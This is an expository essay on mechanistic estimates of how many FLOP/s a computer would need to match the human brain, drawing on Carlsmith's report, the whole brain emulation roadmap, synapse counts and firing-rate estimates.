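# Mechanistic estimates of how much computation a brain performs

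## What the mechanistic estimate asks, and the terms it needs

A mechanistic estimate of a brain's computation is an estimate of how many arithmetic operations per second a computer would need to simulate the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to do what the brain can do. It is usually given in floating point operations per second (FLOP/s). The best-known estimate for the human brain is in Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* Carlsmith found it plausible that between 10^13 and 10^17 FLOP/s is enough. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15, a million billion, is enough, and put the chance that the brain's tasks require more than 10^21 at under 10%. For comparison, he listed the V100, a graphics processor that cost about $10,000 at the time, at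 roughly 10^14 FLOP/s, and the billion-dollar supercomputer Fugaku at about 4 × 10^17.

Carlsmith came to the question through forecasts about artificial intelligence. Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil had earlier tried to predict AI by asking when computer hardware would match the brain. Open Philanthropy wanted the number for a related purpose, because Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra was using brain estimates as one input in investigating when it would become feasible to train various AI systems. Dario Amodei, then a technical advisor to the organisation, suggested the arguments from which the project started, though Carlsmith broadened it considerably and the conclusions are his own. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four methods, of which he gives the mechanistic one the most weight. He also warned that the experts he happened to reach may have leaned towards low figures. The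 range is therefore a careful outsider's judgement of unsettled science rather than a measurement.

### What the simulation has to reproduce

A task, in Carlsmith's sense, is a specified relation between inputs and outputs. His examples include reading a description of a complex software problem and writing code within an hour to solve it, and reading a paper submitted to *Nature* and writing a competent review within a week. A task-functional model is a computer model that performs the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, even if it leaves out biological detail. The model is of a generic human brain. People differ in what they can do, but Carlsmith treats their brains as roughly alike at the precision of these estimates, where a factor of two makes little difference. If a task also needs a body, only the brain's share of the work counts.

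Under this definition, a mechanistic estimate covers the brain's computation but not the biological upkeep that keeps it alive. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Adam Marblestone, 2019-2020*, Marblestone, then a research scientist at Google DeepMind, distinguished the FLOP/s needed to capture everything the brain does, including this upkeep, from the FLOP/s needed to capture what is relevant to computation.

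It also leaves out consciousness, moral status and personal identity, insofar as these involve more than turning inputs into outputs. A machine that matched human performance on every task might or might not be conscious, and we could not tell which from a FLOP/s figure. In discussing how to count future AI minds, *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (Shiller, 2026) similarly lists the amount of cognitive work done, which earlier writers had approached by counting basic operations, separately from the amount of welfare at stake.

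### Neurons, spikes and synapses

A neuron is a cell specialised for sending and receiving signals. Branches called dendrites receive most of the incoming signals. A long fibre called the axon carries signals away from the cell body, and its far end splits into many terminals. Each terminal meets another cell, usually at a dendrite, at a junction called a synapse, where a very narrow gap separates the two cells.

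The neuron's membrane keeps a voltage difference between the inside and outside of the cell, typically around −70 millivolts at rest. If incoming signals push the voltage up to a threshold of about −55 millivolts, channels in the membrane open, ions rush in, and the voltage jumps briefly. This pulse is called a spike, or action potential. It travels down the axon to the terminals, where it lets in calcium, which can trigger the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters into the gap. The neurotransmitters bind to receptors on the receiving neuron and open channels there, slightly raising or lowering that neuron's voltage.

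Modellers often summarise the expected size of the nudge in one number, the synaptic weight. Weights change with the history of activity on both sides of the synapse, and these changes are a large part of how brains learn. The firing rate, which is the average number of spikes a neuron produces per second, also matters throughout.

An adult male human brain contains 86.1 billion neurons, give or take 8.1 billion, and nearly as many cells of other kinds, according to a 2009 count by Azevedo and colleagues that Carlsmith cites. The number of synapses is much less certain, because they are 200 to 500 nanometres across, too small to see without an electron microscope, and start to decay soon after death. Most figures Carlsmith found are between 1,000 and 10,000 synapses per neuron, or about 10^14 to 10^15 in the whole brain. This tenfold range doesn't include the uncertainty about what each synapse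 does.

### Counting operations

Computers store most non-whole numbers in a format like scientific notation, as a string of digits multiplied by a power of two. A floating point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two such numbers. Suppose a simulated neuron is at −70 millivolts and a spike arrives at a synapse with a weight of +0.5. The computer uses one FLOP to add the two numbers, and stores −69.5. If 1,000 spikes a second reach the neuron, the additions require 1,000 FLOP/s. The claim is only that a computer doing enough of these operations could perform the same tasks as the brain, whether or not the brain itself does floating point arithmetic.

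FLOP/s measures only one of the resources a computer needs. A computer must also hold numbers in memory and move them to the units that do the arithmetic, and those units sit idle if either step is too slow. Meeting the memory requirement can take far more hardware than meeting the arithmetic requirement. Ten V100s supply 10^15 FLOP/s, but by Carlsmith's figure each has only about 3 × 10^10 bytes of memory, so storing one byte per synapse in a human brain would take between 3,000 and 30,000 of them.

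People who simulate brains have met both limits. Eugene Izhikevich reported that he lacked the 10,000 terabytes needed to store the synaptic weights of his simulated brain, so he had to regenerate its anatomy at every time step. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a more recent model with 86 billion neurons and 47.8 trillion synapses spread over 14,012 graphics processors. Data transfer was a problem, so its makers partitioned the network and routed messages in two levels to reduce the traffic between processors. Marblestone pointed out that a conventional computer may also need many extra operations to find, fetch and update data stored elsewhere, whereas the brain keeps its long-term memory in the same place as its computing.

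Carlsmith assumes that memory, bandwidth and other resources are available in amounts that let the computer use all of its FLOP/s without significant overheads. He also rules out absurdly large amounts, because a machine with enough memory could look up every answer in a table and do almost no computation. This isolates FLOP/s as the quantity to estimate, but it limits what the estimate shows. If the estimate is 10^15 FLOP/s, a machine with that rating might still be unable to run a brain model because it lacks the memory or bandwidth.

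### Enough, minimum and "equivalent"

Carlsmith's shorter account, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), uses a bridge analogy to separate three questions that discussions of brain computation often run together: how much is enough, what the minimum is, and how much is equivalent. Someone wants to build a brick bridge across a river and wonders whether she has enough bricks. The only river bridge she knows is made of steel. By working out how many bricks would do the job of a given amount of steel, she may become confident that 100,000 bricks are enough. The minimum is then no higher than 100,000, but she can't tell how much lower it might be, because she has studied one bridge and has not worked out the limits of bridge-building. If a passer-by asks how many bricks are *equivalent* to the steel bridge, she can't answer until he explains what he wants to know.

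A mechanistic estimate gives an amount of computation that is enough to perform the brain's tasks, because a faithful enough simulation of the brain's mechanisms would perform them too. This amount may be more than the minimum. A person multiplying two 32-bit numbers in her head uses a great many spikes on a job that takes a computer one FLOP, so for some tasks the brain's method is far from the most efficient. Paul Christiano, another of Open Philanthropy's advisors, expected that for at least some tasks the brain's methods are close to maximally efficient and use most of its resources. If he is right, the minimum for everything a brain can do would not be far below a good mechanistic estimate. Carlsmith did not investigate this claim, and without it the estimate gives only an upper bound on the minimum.

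"Equivalent" is the word most often used for these numbers and the hardest to make sense of. Carlsmith's appendix lists possible meanings. One is the fewest FLOP/s that could perform the tasks by any method. This is the same as the minimum, and it depends on limits of algorithmic efficiency that nobody can determine by examining a brain.

Or they might require the computer to work in a brain-like way, but then they have to say how brain-like. For example, they must decide whether a computer qualifies if it copies the division of labour between the two hemispheres but does everything inside each hemisphere by some alien, hyper-efficient method. The same problem arises with a machine that people understand completely. Carlsmith's example is the MOS 6502, an early microprocessor, running the game *Donkey Kong*. Playing the game the way the chip does could mean reproducing each transistor, each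 logic gate, or only the chip's overall architecture. Each choice requires a different amount of computation, and nothing about the chip determines which one is right. A very detailed standard can also greatly overestimate capacity. Simulating a V100 transistor by transistor would take many more than the 10^14 FLOP/s that the V100 performs.

Another possible meaning depends on what people could build, such as the FLOP/s that the first human-made systems to match the brain will use. This version is the most useful for forecasting AI, and Carlsmith prefers it to others of its kind, but an answer needs a theory of which research programmes and training methods would succeed. Counting "the operations the brain performs" does not help either, because the count depends on what the analyst chooses to treat as a basic operation. For example, a brain opens and closes far more ion channels per second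 than it sends spikes through synapses. The proposal Carlsmith finds promising is to ask how many FLOP/s are needed to match the system on any useful task that a perfectly skilled programmer could get it to do. For a V100, this gives 10^14 FLOP/s, as it should. Applying the proposal to a brain requires first deciding which changes count as programming it and which count as rebuilding it into something else.

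*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) fixes a number by convention. It defines one "brain-equivalent" as 10^16 FLOP/s and states that the unit does not imply that this much computing would reproduce a human mind. It puts the range in the literature at 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP/s and attributes the spread to what each writer chooses to count. This use of the term is reasonable as long as nobody later treats the unit as a discovery about brains.

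"Enough" computation here means enough given the right software. In machine learning, producing the software can take vastly more computation than running it. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that takes about 10^10 FLOP to classify an image and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. For a simulated brain, the corresponding work is fitting the model, which means finding the values that make it behave like the original. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) describes fitting as critical and potentially resource-intensive, but estimates only what is needed to run the model, as mechanistic estimates generally do.

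### The four terms

To get from the brain to a number, Carlsmith looks at signals between cells. His premise, which is open to dispute, is that a process inside a cell matters to the brain's tasks only if it affects the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that reproduces the signalling can then leave out or summarise the rest. He sorts the signalling into parts and adds up their costs:

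> total FLOP/s = synaptic transmission + firing decisions + learning + other signals

Synaptic transmission covers what happens when a spike reaches a synapse and affects the neuron on the other side. The computation it requires is the number of synapses, times the average firing rate, times the FLOP needed for each arriving spike. Firing decisions are the processes by which a neuron's inputs determine whether it spikes, and they require the number of neurons times the FLOP/s needed for each. The output of each process is the input of the other. Learning changes how both behave over time. The remaining term covers all the other ways cells influence one another: chemicals that spread across groups of neurons, signals from non-neuronal cells called glia, direct electrical connections, and local electric fields.

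Synapses outnumber neurons by a thousand or more to one, so adding one FLOP per spike at every synapse raises the total far more than adding one FLOP/s for every neuron. If 10^14 synapses each receive one spike a second, and each spike takes one FLOP to process, the synapses require 10^14 FLOP/s. The firing decisions of 10^11 neurons would require that much only if each neuron's decisions took 1,000 FLOP/s.

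The division is not clean, as Carlsmith admits, since much ordinary spiking may also serve learning. Marblestone thought an early version was reasonable and close to his own. That version had a separate heading for unknown mechanisms, which the published formula includes in "other signals", although nobody can estimate how much computation unknown mechanisms need. The range of 10^13 to 10^17 therefore depends on two claims. The first is that transmission, firing decisions and learning together fit inside it, and the second is that the other signals, however important, do not take a comparable amount of computation to simulate. Carlsmith finds both claims plausible but not at all clear. Either could also be false on its own. Someone who accepts one FLOP per spike may still reject the total because they think learning, or some chemical signal that few people have modelled, takes a thousand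 times more computation.

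## How much biological detail a simulation must keep

Anyone putting numbers into Carlsmith's four terms must first decide what the simulation will track. It could store one number for the average activity of a thousand neurons, or the position and velocity of every molecule in the brain. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) estimates how much computation these choices would require. The report describes how one might scan a particular brain in detail and build a software model that behaves in essentially the same way. Its estimates for a human brain range from 10^15 to 10^43 FLOP/s.

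### The roadmap's levels

Sandberg and Bostrom adapted the levels from a scheme that John Fiala introduced at a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. From the spiking network downwards, each row includes what is in the row above and adds finer detail.

| Level | What the model tracks | Items | FLOP per item | Steps per second | FLOP/s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Populations of neurons | Average activity of groups | 10^13 connections | 1 | 10^2 | 10^15 |
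| Spiking network | Firing of each neuron, state of each synapse | 10^15 connections | 10 | 10^3 | 10^18 |
| Electrophysiology | Voltages, currents and ion channels in parts of neurons | 10^15 compartments with 10 variables each | 10^3 per ms per compartment | 10^4 | 10^22 |
| Metabolome | Concentrations of small molecules, including neurotransmitters | 10^18 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^25 |
| Proteome | Concentrations of proteins, activity of genes | 10^19 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^26 |
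| States of protein complexes | How proteins have joined together | 10^20 | 10^3 | 10^4 | 10^27 |
| Distribution of complexes | Where in the cell they are | 10^21 | 10^3 | 10^6 | 10^30 |
| Single molecules | Random behaviour of each molecule | 10^25 | 10^3 | 10^15 | 10^43 |

Each total should equal the number of items, times the FLOP needed to update one, times the updates per second, but two totals are off by a factor of ten. Carlsmith noticed that the table lists 10^18 for the spiking network, while its inputs give 10^19. The electrophysiology row lists 10^22, but 10^3 FLOP per millisecond for each of 10^15 compartments (the short segments into which a detailed model divides a neuron) gives 10^21. These errors hardly matter in a table that covers 28 orders of magnitude, and Sandberg and Bostrom themselves call the inputs "quite debatable".

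The computation required rises quickly with biological detail because several factors increase together. A simulation of the metabolome tracks a thousand times more items than one of the spiking network, does a hundred times more arithmetic on each item per step, and takes ten times as many steps per second. The steps are shorter because finer processes are faster. Ion channels, for example, open in about 0.1 milliseconds, so a model that follows them needs about 10,000 steps per second.

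In the roadmap's table, moving down one row, from spiking neurons to the electrical behaviour of their parts, multiplies the estimated computation by 10,000. Estimates of the number of synapses in a human brain differ by about a factor of ten, so a perfect count would narrow the estimate much less than a good argument about which row is right. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 is below the spiking row's total partly because he counts computation at a synapse only when a spike arrives there, while the roadmap counts it at every time step.

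Later summaries quote different upper ends for these estimates. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in FLOPS*, a web page that collects published figures, lists only the three levels that the workshop's participants thought most plausible, so its figures from the roadmap stop at 10^25. The page also gives a range of 10^12 to 10^28, which covers estimates by various authors. The highest figure in the roadmap itself is 10^43, and the roadmap lists one further level, for quantum interactions, with a question mark in place of a total. Sandberg and Bostrom think atomic detail is probably excessive, since brain function and psychology seem to depend on larger-scale phenomena.

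### The argument for stopping at signals between cells

A simulation can leave out the details of small, fast processes when the large, slow ones don't depend on them, a property Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. An accurate simulation of a laser can follow the growth and decay of its light without following each atom. A simulated computer can work with bits and ignore the electric currents that carry them. Turbulent fluids lack this separation, so predicting their large-scale motion requires simulating the small scale too. Sandberg and Bostrom's key assumption is that the brain has scale separation at some level, and they say that whole brain emulation would be infeasible without it. They also cite an experiment in which stimulating individual neurons influenced sensory decisions, so small disturbances can sometimes grow enough to change behaviour.

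Carlsmith's premise, which he first heard from Amodei, is that a cell's inner workings matter only through the signals it sends. If so, a simulation can leave out any detail that doesn't affect those signals. If a cell is replaced with a model that sends the same signals in response to the same inputs, the neighbouring cells receive what they would have received anyway and behave as before. If this works for every cell that matters to the brain's tasks, the models together send the same commands to the muscles and perform the same tasks.

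The argument supports leaving detail out of a model, but it doesn't show how much computation the remaining model needs. Getting from a short input to a short output can take a great deal of computation. Carlsmith's example is RSA-240, a number of about 800 bits that is the product of two primes. Finding the primes took the equivalent of roughly 900 years on a single 2.1 GHz core. He roughly estimated that a neuron with 1,000 to 10,000 synapses receives 10,000 to 100,000 bits per second, more than enough to specify a problem of that kind. Neurons presumably don't factor large numbers, and several experts told him that the limited information entering and leaving a neuron suggests the calculation inside is simple. He thought they might well be right, but he was not sure how to get from a limit on bits to a limit on FLOP/s.

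A cell's response also depends on its past. Lasting changes in synapses require changes in which genes are active, and these take minutes to hours. A model that matches a neuron's signals for one second could therefore diverge from the real neuron over a day if it lacks the internal state that slowly changes the neuron's behaviour. *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) describes how mature neurons from the hippocampus, a region important for memory, lose their dendritic spines when they become cold. Spines are the small protrusions on which many synapses sit. They return in the same places when the neurons warm up. People also keep their long-term memories after surgery in which they are deeply cooled and their circulation is stopped. Something other than the spines presumably preserves a record of where they belong.

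This is consistent with the signalling argument, which already requires a model to include any process that changes later signals, but the model may need many more variables than a brief recording would suggest. Updating slow variables takes little computation, however. The metabolome row is based on updating 10^18 variables 10,000 times a second. Updating them all once a minute would require about 2 × 10^19 FLOP/s, roughly 600,000 times less. That is only an illustration, because the chemistry inside neurons runs on timescales from under a millisecond to weeks, and the fast part would still need short time steps. For the slow part, memory would be a bigger constraint than arithmetic, since storing 10^18 variables at one byte each takes a million terabytes by the roadmap's figures.

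Many of those variables may also be redundant. Sandberg and Bostrom report that researchers have identified about 200 chemical species involved in synaptic plasticity, the activity-driven changes in synapses that underlie much learning. Many of these chemicals may do the same few core jobs in parallel, such as starting a change and maintaining it. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a handful of variables per synapse to cover most of the observed phenomena, though they could not say whether a simulation would need the full chemistry.

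### What else the estimate assumes

The estimate also depends on digital computers being able to perform the brain's tasks. Carlsmith assumes that they can and notes that some writers dispute this. He considers only non-quantum computers and sets aside proposals that the brain relies on quantum information processing. Sandberg and Bostrom make a slightly weaker assumption, allowing that some brain activity might be impossible to compute if it has no relevant effect on behaviour.

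The estimate also assumes that a model can make moderate errors. Some error is unavoidable because circuits of as few as three neurons can be chaotic, so tiny differences in their starting state grow until two copies behave differently. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore ask only that an emulation behave as the original might have behaved under the same noise. Modellers often compare a model's errors with the variation in a real neuron's responses to a repeated stimulus. But some of that variation may reflect inputs that the experimenter didn't measure, and a model can score well while still failing seriously. Carlsmith compares this with using statistics about common sounds, volume and turn-taking to predict human conversation, since someone could predict a good deal this way without being able to produce a meaningful sentence.

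Much of the evidence about which errors matter comes from slices of tissue in dishes, or from animals doing very simple tasks. Slices lack almost all of the background activity that a neuron receives in a living brain. Researchers can reliably produce a form of plasticity in a dish in which the order of two spikes determines whether a synapse strengthens or weakens, but direct evidence for it in living brains is limited. Rats in experiments often choose between only two responses, and a model that accounts for such choices may leave out something that a person needs in order to review a scientific paper.

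### Noise and ancestry

Randomness in the brain gives some reason to think that molecular detail is dispensable. Ion channels behave partly at random, which can shift the timing of a spike by a millisecond or so, yet brains keep working. In a 2013 paper that Carlsmith quotes, Sandberg argued that a brain whose functioning was sensitive to microscopic properties would behave erratically. A simulation by Izhikevich and Gerald Edelman gives a similar reason. Disturbing one spike out of millions completely reorganised the network's firing within half a second, so a single stray spike could ruin a brain's tasks if they depended on reproducing one exact pattern of spikes. Izhikevich and Edelman were unsure how to interpret this result, however.

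However, noise limits only how precisely a simulation needs to store each quantity, not how many quantities there are or how much arithmetic connects them. Various experts told Carlsmith that noise might set an upper bound on the computation required, but he didn't know how to identify the bound and did not try. Cells may also need elaborate machinery because their parts are noisy. Some chemical networks can hold either of two stable states in a large volume but lose that stability in a space as small as a synaptic spine, where there are very few molecules. Sandberg and Bostrom infer that reliable synapses probably depend on proteins that bind together or stay close to membranes. They add that a simulation might need only the statistics of these arrangements.

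A physicist and a neuroscientist whom Carlsmith consulted argued that evolution is more likely to have built the human brain by rearranging simple neurons than by adding a great deal of computation inside each one. Early neurons probably did something very simple, such as triggering a movement in response to a stimulus, and evolution tends to adjust and recombine existing parts. Human neurons also look fairly similar to those of much simpler animals.

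Carlsmith found this interesting but didn't look into it. The neuroscientist Erik De Schutter told him that evolution works by adding complexity rather than by simplifying, which is a reason for doubt. The resemblance between human neurons and those of simple animals also suggests only that the two are about equally complicated, and both could be very complicated. A low estimate would require separate evidence that the simple animals' neurons are easy to model.

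### Who has to prove what

Since none of these arguments settles the matter, a lot depends on what people assume before they look at the evidence. Carlsmith found that some experts, such as the neuroscientist Markus Meister, start with simple models that have had some success and ask for a strong reason to add anything. Others start with the brain's full biophysical complexity and want a strong reason to leave anything out. Stephen Larson, who works on the OpenWorm project to simulate the worm *C. elegans*, thought that under this much uncertainty people should focus on the most conservative, worst-case estimates.

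Larson also suspected selection bias in the record of simple models. Researchers may publish the cases where simple models succeed, while the remaining cases stay unsolved because simple models fail there. The successes would then be weak evidence about the rest of the brain. Carlsmith, partly influenced by Marblestone, suggests another explanation for the unsolved cases. Most of the successes are in sensory and motor systems near the edge of the nervous system, where experimenters can identify and control the inputs and outputs. Deeper in the brain, they often don't know what task a circuit performs, so they couldn't recognise an adequate model of it.

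Both starting points make sense for some purposes. Someone who needs a figure that will almost certainly be enough should follow Larson. For a best guess, either starting point assumes the answer, and Carlsmith is right to separate how neuroscientists should work from what we should now expect them to find eventually. A neuroscientist may choose a simple model because it is easy to run and understand, while believing that a full account will need more detail. De Schutter, by contrast, favoured detailed modelling because studying the mechanisms may eventually show which of them a model can simplify.

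Sandberg and Bostrom propose replacing these defaults with evidence. Researchers would model a small system at the highest resolution they can manage, then simplify the model step by step and see when its behaviour changes. This comparison would only show whether a simpler model matches the detailed one, so researchers would still have to check the detailed model against the animal.

### A microprocessor as a test case

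Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested whether better recordings would eventually reveal which details matter. They used the MOS 6502, the chip in Carlsmith's *Donkey Kong* example. Engineers understand the chip completely, so Jonas and Kording could check whether standard neuroscience methods led to the right account of it. An earlier team had photographed the chip's surface and worked out the connections between its 3,510 transistors. This allowed a simulation that recorded the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire, about 1.5 gigabytes of data per second, while the simulated chip ran *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* or *Pitfall*.

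Jonas and Kording then treated the chip as an unfamiliar brain. To imitate studies of brain damage, they disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and disabling any of 1,560 stopped all three games. Disabling some of the others stopped only one game. These transistors perform simple functions such as addition, so a researcher who concluded that one was specific to *Donkey Kong* would be wrong, and the result would probably not carry over to another game. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several apparent types, although the chip has only one physical type. The methods found real structure in the data, but Jonas and Kording could not use it to work out how the processor handles information.

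Jonas and Kording's failure to explain a chip with neuroscience methods is a reason for caution about confident claims that estimates of brain computation can ignore some biological detail. Neuroscientists use similar methods to interpret the brain, and have far less data about it than Jonas and Kording had about the chip. The failure is not evidence that the brain needs more FLOP/s, since the methods failed even though the chip's computation is modest.

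The study also offers some encouragement to people who want to simulate brains. The simulation of the chip was perfect, even though the analysis explained so little, because the complete wiring and the behaviour of a single transistor were already known. Sandberg and Bostrom hope that brain emulation will similarly require accurate data on the parts and the rules by which they change, but not an understanding of how the whole produces intelligence. However, the chip's designers had made transistors that behave as predictable switches, so everyone knew in advance at which level to simulate it, whereas nobody has a comparable specification for a neuron.

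### What experts believe

At the 2007 Oxford workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom informally polled participants on how much detail a brain emulation would need. The consensus appeared to be somewhere between the spiking network and the metabolome, which would require 10^18 to 10^25 FLOP/s. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that at least the first emulations might need the states or locations of protein complexes, although later ones could mostly operate at the level of spiking networks or electrophysiology.

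The poll is weak evidence. The organisers had invited people to discuss how to emulate a brain, and the report names only 13 participants. Carlsmith suspects strong selection effects. The poll also concerned a more demanding goal than his estimate does, because the roadmap's ultimate aim is to copy a particular person's brain, with most of its memories and skills. Some participants thought that reproducing a person's individual properties would require at least the electrophysiology level. A model that only has to perform human tasks might need less detail.

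The experts Carlsmith interviewed leaned toward lower estimates overall. A number of them expected comparatively simple neuron models to be enough, though others were agnostic or sympathetic to higher figures. Many said that opinions on this subject, sometimes including their own, come partly from gut feeling, training, or wanting their own research to be important or tractable.

A much larger survey, which Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues ran in 2024, asked neuroscientists about the physical basis of long-term memory, which a simulation must preserve. It found that 70.5% agreed that long-term memories consist primarily of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths, rather than molecular or subcellular details. An earlier paper, *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* (Abraham, Jones and Glanzman, 2019), found that the vast majority of studies supported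 a role for synapses but that conclusive evidence was still missing.

That figure may be biased. The survey had 312 participants, but only 12.1% of the memory specialists and 7.3% of the general neuroscientists it reached responded, and people interested in the subject may have been more willing to answer. The question also began by presenting the synaptic view and citing a paper in its favour, which may have encouraged agreement.

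The respondents agreed much less about the scale at which the crucial information is found. A majority thought that reading a memory from a static snapshot of a brain would, in at least some instances, require measuring the types and locations of individual biomolecules. Measuring a molecule is different from simulating it, so this result doesn't necessarily support one of the more computationally demanding rows in the roadmap's table. For example, some synapses are silent because they lack a certain kind of receptor, but they look the same as working synapses under an electron microscope. A scanner might have to detect the receptor molecules to tell the two apart, while the simulation could store the result as a single synaptic weight.

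## The cost of passing spikes across synapses

The most common way to estimate a brain's computation is to count how often spikes arrive at synapses and allow a fixed amount of arithmetic for each arrival. Carlsmith's term for synaptic transmission multiplies the number of synapses, the average firing rate and the FLOP per arriving spike. He estimates that 10^13 to 10^15 spikes arrive at synapses per second across the whole brain. He allows 1 to 100 FLOP for each arrival, so this term alone spans his full range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s. Strictly, the firing rate should be averaged over synapses, because a neuron with 10,000 outgoing synapses causes ten times as many arrivals per spike as a neuron with 1,000, but estimates generally use the average over neurons.

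### Counting synapses

The usual figure of 10^14 to 10^15 synapses comes from multiplying the number of neurons by the number of synapses per neuron, and this product can be too high by a factor of two. Every synapse joins two neurons, so if the count per neuron includes both incoming and outgoing synapses, the product counts each synapse twice. *On human nanoscale synaptome* halves the product for this reason. If the count per neuron includes only incoming synapses, the full product is correct.

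Another approach is to count the synapses in small pieces of tissue and scale up by volume. A focused ion beam shaves a very thin layer off a block of tissue, an electron microscope photographs the new surface, and the machine repeats this until the images form a three-dimensional stack. Researchers then identify synapses by their features, which *Three-dimensional distribution of cortical synapses* lists as small sacs of neurotransmitter on one side, a gap, and dense material along both membranes. They count synapses that cross certain faces of the counted volume and discard those that cross the others, since including every synapse that crosses a face would inflate the density.

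*Volume electron microscopy reveals unique laminar synaptic characteristics* applied this method to the human entorhinal cortex, a region that connects the hippocampus with much of the rest of the cortex. Its 63 stacks contained 12,974 synapses, of which 8,605 remained after applying the edge rule. Dividing the counts by the volumes for three of the layers gives 0.46 to 0.52 synapses per cubic micrometre. *3D Analysis of the Synaptic Organization in the Entorhinal Cortex* found 0.40 and 0.43 in two layers of the same region in people without Alzheimer's disease, and about 40% fewer in people with it. Mouse cortex has a higher density of about one synapse per cubic micrometre, according to *SynEM, automated synapse detection for connectomics*.

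*The Cost of Cortical Computation* (Lennie, 2003) used a density of 0.7 synapses per cubic micrometre for human neocortex, the folded outer sheet of the brain. With the paper's volume of 475 cubic centimetres, that implies 3.3 × 10^14 synapses. The newer entorhinal densities would give 1.9 × 10^14 to 2.5 × 10^14 for the same volume. Tang and colleagues (2001) counted 1.64 × 10^14 in the neocortex of five young men, on average. These figures agree to within about a factor of two, which is good by the standards of this subject.

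The scaling is still a long extrapolation, because the 63 stacks cover about one part in 17 billion of the neocortex's volume and come from one region that may not be typical. They also exclude cell bodies and blood vessels, so multiplying their density by the volume of the whole cortex somewhat overstates the total. Rollenhagen and Lübke (2025) explain in *The synaptic organization of the human temporal lobe neocortex* that human tissue is hard to get, and that much of it comes from patients having surgery for epilepsy or tumours. Tissue from people who have died is easier to get but may have decayed. However, in *Volume electron microscopy reveals 3D synaptic nanoarchitecture in postmortem human prefrontal cortex*, Glausier, Bouchet-Marquis and colleagues (2024) found that their measurements of synapses closely matched those from experimental tissue without such damage. A full count won't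 be available soon. *A Brief History of Simulation Neuroscience* cites an estimate that mapping every synapse in one human brain would take about 10 million years with the techniques it describes.

AI Impacts infers from published counts that the neocortex contains between a third and most of the brain's synapses, and estimates that the whole brain has 1.8 × 10^14 to 3.2 × 10^14. If the neocortex had 2 × 10^14 synapses and these were only a third of the total, the brain would have 6 × 10^14. The tissue counts therefore favour the lower half of the usual range, and 10^15 looks high.

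### How often neurons fire

Recordings from living brains suggest that neurons usually fire between 0.01 and 10 times per second, though they can briefly exceed 100. These recordings probably overstate the average, because an electrode detects a neuron only when it spikes and so misses any that stay silent throughout the experiment. Shoham and colleagues estimated in 2005 that at least 90% of neurons may be silent enough to escape detection.

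AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* uses this estimate to correct recordings from visual cortex. In one study, which used only cells that responded to visual stimuli, neurons fired about 4 times per second in anaesthetised cats shown natural scenes and 14 to 18 times per second in awake macaques. Dividing by ten reduces these rates to roughly 0.3 to 1.8 per second. The correction is crude because it assumes that the missed neurons contribute almost nothing and that their proportion is the same everywhere. Some types of cell, such as the Purkinje cells of the cerebellum, are clearly not silent.

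Lennie avoided this sampling problem by estimating how many spikes the brain's energy supply could support. Human cortex at rest uses about 0.40 micromoles of glucose per gram per minute. For 475 grams of cortex, this provides 3.4 × 10^21 molecules per minute of ATP, which powers most work in cells. About half of this ATP powers the pumps that move sodium and potassium ions back across cell membranes. Of the pumps' share, 1.3 × 10^21 molecules keep neurons and glia at their resting voltages, which leaves 3.9 × 10^20 to reverse the ion movements that spikes cause.

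A spike uses a lot of energy because it moves ions in the neuron that fires and in the thousands of neurons it reaches. Lennie started from Attwell and Laughlin's energy budget for rodents and scaled it up for the longer branches and more numerous synapses of human neurons. He estimated that reversing the ion movements from one spike takes 2.2 × 10^9 ATP molecules. At that energy per spike, the available energy allows the 19 billion cortical neurons to fire an average of 0.16 spikes per second each, or about one every six seconds.

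The result is uncertain because the energy for spikes is calculated by subtracting one large, uncertain number from another. If the pumps use 40% of the cortex's energy instead of 50%, the sustainable rate falls to 0.02 per second. If they use 60%, it rises to 0.30. Lennie also calculated a rate of 0.94 per second by combining several assumptions that reduce the energy each spike needs or increase the energy available. These included less reliable synapses, thicker axons and dendrites, higher glucose use and a larger share of energy for the pumps.

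Later work points to somewhat higher firing rates. Attwell and Laughlin estimated that sending one spike through a rodent neuron uses 3.84 × 10^8 ATP molecules, excluding its effects at synapses but including a fourfold allowance for inefficiency. A revised budget by Howarth and colleagues, cited in *Energetic Constraints Produce Self-sustained Oscillatory Dynamics in Neuronal Networks*, lowers this to 1.19 × 10^8. Making the same proportional cut in Lennie's calculation raises the rate only from 0.16 to about 0.22, because more than half of the energy used by a spike is used at the synapses it reaches.

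Lennie's estimate of the energy neurons use at rest may also be too high. MIT News reported that researchers comparing neurons across mammals found a much lower density of ion channels in human neurons than their size would predict. With fewer channels, neurons have fewer ions to pump back. If this reduced total resting energy use by a quarter, Lennie's method would allow about 0.29 spikes per second. The cortex could also have fewer neurons than Lennie assumed, which would leave more energy for each. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* gives 12 to 16 billion.

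None of these changes brings the average close to 10 spikes per second. *Approximate invariance of metabolic energy per synapse during development in mammalian brains* (2012) estimates that primate cortex uses 1.6 × 10^5 to 2.8 × 10^5 ATP molecules per synapse per second. In Lennie's calculation, a spike uses 2.4 × 10^9 ATP molecules and reaches 17,500 synapses, which comes to about 1.4 × 10^5 molecules per synapse. Even if the cortex used all its energy on spikes and none on resting voltages or cell maintenance, its neurons could average only 1.2 to 2 spikes per second. An average of 10 would require a spike to use several times less energy than Lennie estimated.

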